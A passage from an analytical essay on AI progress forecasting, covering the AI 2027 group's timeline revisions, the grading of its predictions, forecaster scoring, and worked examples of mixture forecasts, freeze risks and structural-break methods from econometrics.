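The AGI dates up to January 2026 come from *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026). For April 2026, the table subtracts the year and a half by which the group said its AGI medians had moved. Comparing dates for different milestones would exaggerate the changes. For example, Kokotajlo's December 2030 date is for AGI, but his 2027 date is for an earlier stage. The dates from August 2026 onwards also assume no deliberate slowdown, whereas the group's members had not previously agreed on whether to allow for one.

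In July 2025, Lifland moved his date back partly because the group had corrected errors in its model. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) gives the reasons for the April 2026 revision. New measurements led Kokotajlo to cut his estimate of the time horizon's doubling time from 5.5 months to 4. Impressed by Claude Opus 4.6, he also lowered the 80% horizon that he thought an Automated Coder would need from three years to one. At four months per doubling, the second change alone brings the date forward by about six months.

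Outsiders read too much into the delay. Kokotajlo's median had moved only from 2028 to about 2030, but in November 2025 Marcus wrote in *The AI 2027 doomsday scenario has officially been postponed* that AGI was not coming during President Trump's second term "and never was". Some newspapers made the change look larger by comparing the group's old most likely year, 2027, with its new median. The later reversal does not prove Marcus wrong either, because it is another forecast, not an outcome.

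### Grading *AI 2027*

In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) estimated that AI progressed in 2025 at about 65% of the pace in the scenario *AI 2027*. The scenario was published in April 2025, and its takeoff runs through 2027, from 21 to 33 months after publication. If progress continued at 65% of the scenario's pace, the takeoff would instead run from 32 to 51 months after publication, or from late 2027 to mid-2029.

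The grade depends on how the predictions are combined. Lifland and Kokotajlo averaged categories such as benchmarks and revenue, because seven of their 15 predictions concerned computing power. Averaging the individual predictions instead gives 75%. Results also varied widely:

- The best SWE-bench Verified score in mid-2025 was 74.5%, when the scenario had 85%.
- OpenAI's yearly revenue rate reached about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion.
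- Its valuation reached $500 billion in October 2025, four months late.

A critic on Second Thoughts objected that the 65% came mostly from measures far from real-world ability, while AI's boost to research was only 17% of what was predicted. A member of the AI Futures Project replied that AI companies' revenue had since exceeded the scenario's forecast. The project attributes the 17% result largely to its own starting estimate, which it made before a METR trial found that AI tools slowed programmers down. By late 2025, it thought AI was helping about as much as it had originally estimated for the start of that year.

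In August 2026, Lifland and colleagues raised the grade to between 70% and 90%, and used 75% as a working figure. The grade may have risen partly because they had dropped the benchmark predictions for mid-2025, including the one for SWE-bench. They also found clear misses, such as the scenario's prediction that the Chinese government would merge the country's AI projects by mid-2026.

Three months later, METR's estimate of acceleration at Anthropic put AI's boost to progress five months ahead of the scenario. This measure had lagged furthest behind but now seemed to be in front. The average grade had obscured the possibility that the part most important for a takeoff could speed up on its own.

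### Good updating or narrow ranges?

Large revisions can be a sign of good forecasting, since strong evidence should change people's minds. In August, Lifland gave an Automated Coder a 10% chance of arriving by June 2027. A superhuman AI researcher normally comes later, so he would probably have given it no more than a 10–20% chance of arriving by the end of 2027. Raising that to 50% requires evidence that is four to nine times as likely if the milestone is close as if it is not. A single reliable, detailed report from inside a leading company could be strong enough.

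The direction of past revisions is a more useful test. A forecaster who expects to raise a probability next month should raise it now, so the direction of the next change should be hard to predict. Kokotajlo has revised his forecast six times since April 2025, moving it later three times and then earlier three times. Six coin tosses would switch between heads and tails at most once 19% of the time, so this pattern is weak evidence that his revisions were predictable. Lifland's earlier record looks more like he was slow to update. Between 2021 and April 2025, his AGI median moved from 2060 to 2050, 2038, 2035, 2032 and 2031. Five changes in the same direction would happen by chance only about 6% of the time. He made the first change after admitting that he had "badly underestimated" progress on MATH and MMLU.

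Even in Kokotajlo's version of the model, the November surprise had less than a 4% chance, which suggests that the ranges were also too narrow at the fast end. Zvi notes that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. Lifland's range for an Automated Coder extended to 2070, but including late dates doesn't help a forecaster anticipate a fast year.

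Zvi thinks people should have made a large part of this change months earlier, because AI companies were already describing rapid acceleration. He is partly right, but those companies benefit from excitement about their products, and in its public risk report in August, Anthropic had described less than a doubling. It was reasonable to wait for outside evidence, but harder to justify giving rapid acceleration so little weight in the meantime.

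Lifland's view of his record shows that such judgements are provisional. In 2025, he forecast a milestone similar to the Automated Coder for 2030, later than the December 2028 date from the group's model. In August 2026, he was glad he had been more cautious and thought 2030 looked more accurate. By November, he expected a more advanced milestone, the superhuman AI researcher, in 2027.

### What record would justify more weight on breaks?

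The contests cover only about five years, and dozens of missed forecasts may reflect only three or four independent surprises, because Minerva, GPT-4 and the first reasoning models each raised scores on several benchmarks at once. The period also contains no long plateau, in which forecasters who have learned to expect faster progress might do badly.

Record scores also make underestimates look worse than overestimates, because a record cannot fall. If MATH had stayed at 7%, the 2022 forecast would have been 6 points too high, but it was 38 points too low. A sound median will sometimes miss by that much if there is a small chance of a very large jump, so forecasters should also be judged on the probability they gave the jump.

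The logarithmic score gives each forecaster the natural logarithm of the probability they assigned to what happened. Suppose one forecaster gives a sharp acceleration a 4% chance each year and another gives it 20%. The second gains ln(0.20/0.04), or 1.61 points, on the first in a year with an acceleration, and loses ln(0.96/0.80), or 0.18 points, in a year without one. It takes nine years without an acceleration to erase the gain from one, so the second forecaster scores higher over time if accelerations happen in more than about one year in ten.

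One dramatic year justifies raising the estimated probability of breaks somewhat, but it cannot establish how often they happen. Suppose forecasters give breaks a 10% chance when the true rate is 30%. With 20 independent forecasts, a test with a 4% false-alarm rate would detect the error about three times in four. Collecting that many yearly forecasts from a single index would take 20 years. Using several measures would be faster, but only if they do not all jump when the same new model comes out. Forecasters would also have to define a break in advance and give separate probabilities for faster and slower growth.

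## What changes when the alternatives are given weights?

A mixture forecast combines the no-takeoff case with alternatives such as a plateau, a freeze or a faster pace, and weights each by its probability. The most prominent forecasts include no probability for a freeze, so the example here uses invented weights to show the arithmetic.

### The same median for two different forecasts

Suppose the ECI gains 15 points a year if the trend continues, or 30 over two years. The two-year gain is 60 points if the pace doubles and 6 if progress slows to a plateau of 3 points a year. If progress freezes for a year and doesn't catch up, the gain is 15 points, from the one year of normal growth. A forecaster starts with the first set of weights in the table, then switches to the second after seeing signs of acceleration.

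| Course | Gain over two years | First weights | Revised weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plateau | 6 | 15% | 10% |
| Year-long freeze | 15 | 10% | 10% |
| Trend continues | 30 | 50% | 35% |
| Pace doubles | 60 | 25% | 45% |
| **Mean gain** | | 32.4 | 39.6 |
| **Median gain** | | 30 | 30 |
| **Gain on the likeliest course** | | 30 | 60 |

The median gain is 30 under both sets of weights, even though the revised weights make a doubled pace the most likely course. The plateau and the freeze, which have the smallest gains, together hold 25% of the first weights, and adding the continuing trend, with its gain of 30, brings the total to 75%. With the revised weights, the total goes from 20% to 55%, so it still passes 50% at a gain of 30. If the weight on a doubled pace rose from 45% to 51%, the median would rise to 60.

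The leap happens because each course is given only one possible gain, when in reality each would cover a range. If the gains follow bell curves around the values in the table, with standard deviations of 3 points for the plateau, 5 for the freeze, 6 for the trend and 12 for the doubled pace, the median moves from 30 with the first weights to 36 with the revised ones. Shifting weight from the trend to the doubled pace until the doubled pace has 51% moves the median only to about 40.

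The spread in possible gains also makes "most likely" ambiguous. With the revised weights, the most likely course is a doubled pace, but the most likely single gain is still close to 30, because the 45% weight on a doubled pace is spread over a much wider range of values.

None of the four courses is a takeoff. If the forecaster starts from the first set of weights and moves 5% of the total weight from the trend to a takeoff that adds 200 points, the mean rises from 32.4 to 40.9. If the takeoff adds 400 points, the mean rises to 50.9. The mean therefore depends heavily on the size of the takeoff, which nobody can estimate well, while the median stays at 30 regardless of that size.

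### Turning a yearly risk into a weight

People often think about a freeze as a risk per year, or hazard rate. If the hazard rate is 15%, each year has an 85% chance of passing without a freeze. The chance that two years pass without one is 0.85 × 0.85 = 72%, so the chance of a freeze within two years is 28%. If the hazard rate is 30%, that chance is 51%.

The 10% weight in the first mixture corresponds to a hazard of only about 5% a year. A forecaster who thinks the hazard is 15% a year should raise that weight to 28% and reduce the others. Reducing them proportionally lowers the mean gain from 32.4 to 29.

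A freeze that begins 18 months from now can remove only six months of growth from a two-year forecast. With a 15% hazard, a year-long freeze would therefore remove about 12 points on average within the two years, rather than 15.

### Fast progress and the risk of a freeze

A doubled pace and a freeze can both happen, although the mixture has so far treated them as alternatives. Fast progress also makes a freeze more likely. Suppose the underlying pace has a 60% chance of following the trend, a 25% chance of doubling and a 15% chance of falling to a plateau. Suppose also that the yearly hazard of a freeze is 15%, or 30% if the pace doubles. For simplicity, assume that a freeze halves the two-year gain.

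| Underlying pace | No freeze | Year-long freeze |
|---|---|---|
| Doubled | 12% (gain of 60) | 13% (gain of 30) |
| Trend | 43% (gain of 30) | 17% (gain of 15) |
| Plateau | 11% (gain of 6) | 4% (gain of 3) |

If the hazard were 15% at every pace, the chance of gaining 60 points would be 18% instead of 12%. A forecaster who treats the two risks as independent therefore overstates the chance of the largest gain by half.

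In 13% of these futures, AI progresses twice as fast as before until people stop it, and the index ends up exactly on the old trend line. The forecast would look accurate, but it could be badly wrong about the following year, when growth might resume at 30 points rather than 15.

A freeze could also make a plateau more likely by scaring off lenders. With a 28% chance of a freeze and a 15% chance of a plateau, the chance of both is 4% if they are independent and 8% if a freeze doubles the risk of a plateau.

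Forecasts can change the odds. Sarma and colleagues give the example of Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. Chip companies used it to plan their investments, which helped keep it true. A forecast of steady AI progress might likewise attract the money that sustains it, while a widely believed forecast of a takeoff might provoke a freeze.

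### When should forecasters discard old data?

The gain on each course also needs an estimate, and economists have long studied how to make one after a trend changes. Castle, Clements and Hendry's *An Overview of Forecasting Facing Breaks* (2016) attributes most serious forecasting failures to location shifts, sudden changes in the average around which a series moves. After such a shift, an unchanged model's forecasts keep missing in the same direction. In a simple model, other changes make the errors larger but don't make the forecasts consistently too high or too low.

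One remedy is to add the latest error to the next forecast. Claude Fable 5.2 scored six points above the ECI trend line, so this method raises the next forecast by six points. This is the same as starting the forecast from the latest record.

Castle and colleagues compare such methods to insurance, because they help after a break and reduce accuracy when there is none. For UK economic growth between 2008 and mid-2011, the correction cut a simple model's typical error from 1.6 percentage points to 1.0. For UK unemployment between 2009 and 2014, which had no comparable shift, it raised the best model's error from 0.8 to 1.1.

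A forecaster can't tell from one surprising score whether to take this precaution, because a single value after a break looks exactly like a measurement error.

A change of slope raises a different problem, because the earlier data reflect the old pace and the later data are scarce. Pesaran and Timmermann (2006), in *Selection of Estimation Window in the Presence of Breaks*, show that forecasts can be more accurate when they include data from before the break. The older data bias the forecast but reduce its random error. They help most when the break is small, when the series has become noisier since, and when there are few new observations.

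Suppose a company's old pace has a standard error of 1 point a year, while its new pace, estimated from a few months of scores, has a standard error of 5. The most accurate estimate is a weighted average of the two, with

weight on old pace = 5² / (5² + 1² + D²)

where D is the true difference between the paces. If D is 3 points, the old pace should get 71% of the weight, which reduces the typical error from 5 points to 2.7. If D is 14, roughly what a doubling would mean, the old pace should get 11%, and the error falls only to 4.7.

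The formula requires D, which the forecaster is trying to find out. In simulations, Pesaran and Timmermann found that estimating this trade-off from the data usually worked slightly worse than discarding everything before the estimated break. Discarding old data did well when breaks were large and easy to detect. For small breaks, it was better to average forecasts from several periods without trying to date the break.

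Recent breaks are especially hard to date. When a large break came at observation 75 out of 100, the standard test placed it at 62 on average. This may be another reason the estimated start of AI's 2024 speed-up comes before the first reasoning model.

Doubling times from three periods gave forecasts of about 130, 390 and 1,740 hours for METR's time horizon at the end of 2027. Averaging the logarithms of these forecasts, so that the longest does not dominate, gives about 450 hours. This is a sensible compromise if nobody can tell which period best represents the future, but it assumes that no new break will happen before the end of 2027.

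### Breaks that can reverse

In *Regime-Switching Models* (2005), the economist James Hamilton objects to models in which a series changes at a particular date, because nobody could have predicted that change with certainty. He allows for future breaks by treating the current regime as a hidden state that has some probability of switching in each period. A permanent break is the special case in which the probability of switching back is zero.

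Allowing for reversals lowers the expected gain from a fast regime. Suppose AI is gaining 30 points a year and has a 20% chance of returning to 15 points a year before the second year. The expected two-year gain is 30 + (0.8 × 30) + (0.2 × 15) = 57 points rather than 60. If the chance of reversal is 50%, the expected gain is 52.5 points.

Normal growth can resume without restoring the old level. Hamilton (1989), in *A New Approach to the Economic Analysis of Nonstationary Time Series*, applied the method to US output after the Second World War and found repeated shifts between growth and contraction. A typical recession left output permanently 3% lower. After an AI freeze without catch-up, normal growth would likewise resume, but the level would stay lower than it would have been without the freeze.

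Postwar America had many recessions, so economists can use them to estimate how often the economy switches regime. Frontier AI as a whole has had one clear change of pace since GPT-4's release in March 2023. If breaks occur at random, one break in 3.7 years is compatible with anything from one every 150 years to three every two years. This record can barely support a model with two regimes. Hamilton notes that most applications use only two or three, because data with few switches can't support more.

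### How much should one reading change the weights?

Hamilton's method updates the probability of each regime whenever new data arrive. For a fast and a normal regime, the rule is

new probability of fast regime = qa / (qa + (1 − q)b)

Here q is the probability of being in the fast regime, allowing for a possible switch, before the new data are taken into account. The probability of seeing such data is a in the fast regime and b in the normal one.

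Suppose q is 25%, and a test is positive 80% of the time when acceleration is real and 20% of the time when it is not. A positive result would raise the probability of the fast regime from 25% to 0.20 / (0.20 + 0.15), or 57%, and a negative result would lower it from 25% to 8%.

The false-alarm rate (b) makes a large difference. The table applies the result to the first mixture, keeping the other three courses in their original proportions.

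| False-alarm rate | Chance of a doubled pace | Mean gain | Median gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 84% | 54 | 60 |
| 10% | 73% | 50 | 60 |
| 20% | 57% | 44 | 60 |
| 38% | 41% | 38 | 30 |
| 80% | 25% | 32 | 30 |

The median drops from 60 to 30 when the false-alarm rate rises above about 27%. At 38%, the rate Ho and colleagues measured for their own test, a doubled pace is still less likely than not after a positive result. At 80%, a positive result is equally likely whether or not the acceleration is real, so it doesn't change the probability of a doubled pace.

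No one can say which side of that line METR's estimate of acceleration at Anthropic falls on. METR reports that much of the evidence Anthropic removed had several plausible interpretations, so a very low false-alarm rate is hard to justify.

A change in the test can also cause a false alarm. Costa (2026), in *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, compared METR's measurements of seven models on the old and new versions of its task suite. Each doubling on the old version corresponded to about 1.2 doublings on the new one. A steady seven-month doubling time on the old scale would therefore become 5.8 months on the new one, and anyone who joined the two series without adjusting them would see a speed-up that never happened. The 95% interval runs from 1.02 to 1.39, so seven models are too few for a precise correction. Costa estimates that reliably detecting a 10% difference between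 the scales would take about 31 models.

Additional tests help most when their errors are independent. A second positive result from an equally accurate, independent test would raise the chance of a doubled pace from 57% to 84%. If the second test had a 50% chance of merely repeating the first one's result, the chance would rise only to 67%.

Costa collected 71 quantitative results on frontier AI, and 52 of them came from METR's time-horizon work. By a measure of concentration, the collection was less diverse than one drawn equally from two sources. Costa chose the sample for a particular analysis, so METR's share would be different in a full survey of the field. But dozens of results from the same tasks and methods can all be wrong in the same direction, and a forecaster who counts each as new evidence will become far too confident.

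### Planning for the tails

Harm does not grow in proportion to the index, so a government that prepares only for the median can be unprepared for a larger gain. Suppose its safeguards are adequate for a gain of 30 points, but a gain of 60 would cause 100 units of damage. With the first weights, the median damage is zero and the expected damage is 25 units. If additional safeguards cost 5 units and prevent 80% of the damage, they are worth buying when the chance of a 60-point gain is above 5/80, or about 6%.

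The lower tail matters to others, such as a bank that lends money for data centres. The bank may lose little if AI progresses faster than expected, but a lot if a plateau or a freeze leaves the buildings half empty. With the first weights, the plateau and the freeze together have a 25% chance, which a median of 30 doesn't show.

A mean of 32.4 looks more precise than it is, because every weight behind it is a guess. If the chance of a doubled pace could be anywhere from 10% to 45%, and the other courses keep their proportions, the mean could be anywhere from 27 to 40. The list of courses is also a guess, as the effect of adding a takeoff shows. Planners can rely less on such numbers if they agree in advance on events that would make them reconsider, as Sarma and colleagues advise. One of their examples is AI automating more than half of AI research. By Anthropic's own measure, AI did about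 a quarter of the company's research and development largely on its own in August.

The objection is right about the decimal point, but leaving out the weights doesn't remove the guesswork, because planning only for the trend line treats the alternatives as having no chance of happening. It is better to check whether the decision changes across the range of weights that reasonable people might choose. The decision to buy the extra safeguards doesn't change, because even a 10% chance of a 60-point gain is above the 6% needed to justify them. If the safeguards cost 30 units instead of 5, the chance would have to be above 37.5%. They would then be worth buying with the revised weights but not with the first ones, and the government would need better evidence to decide.
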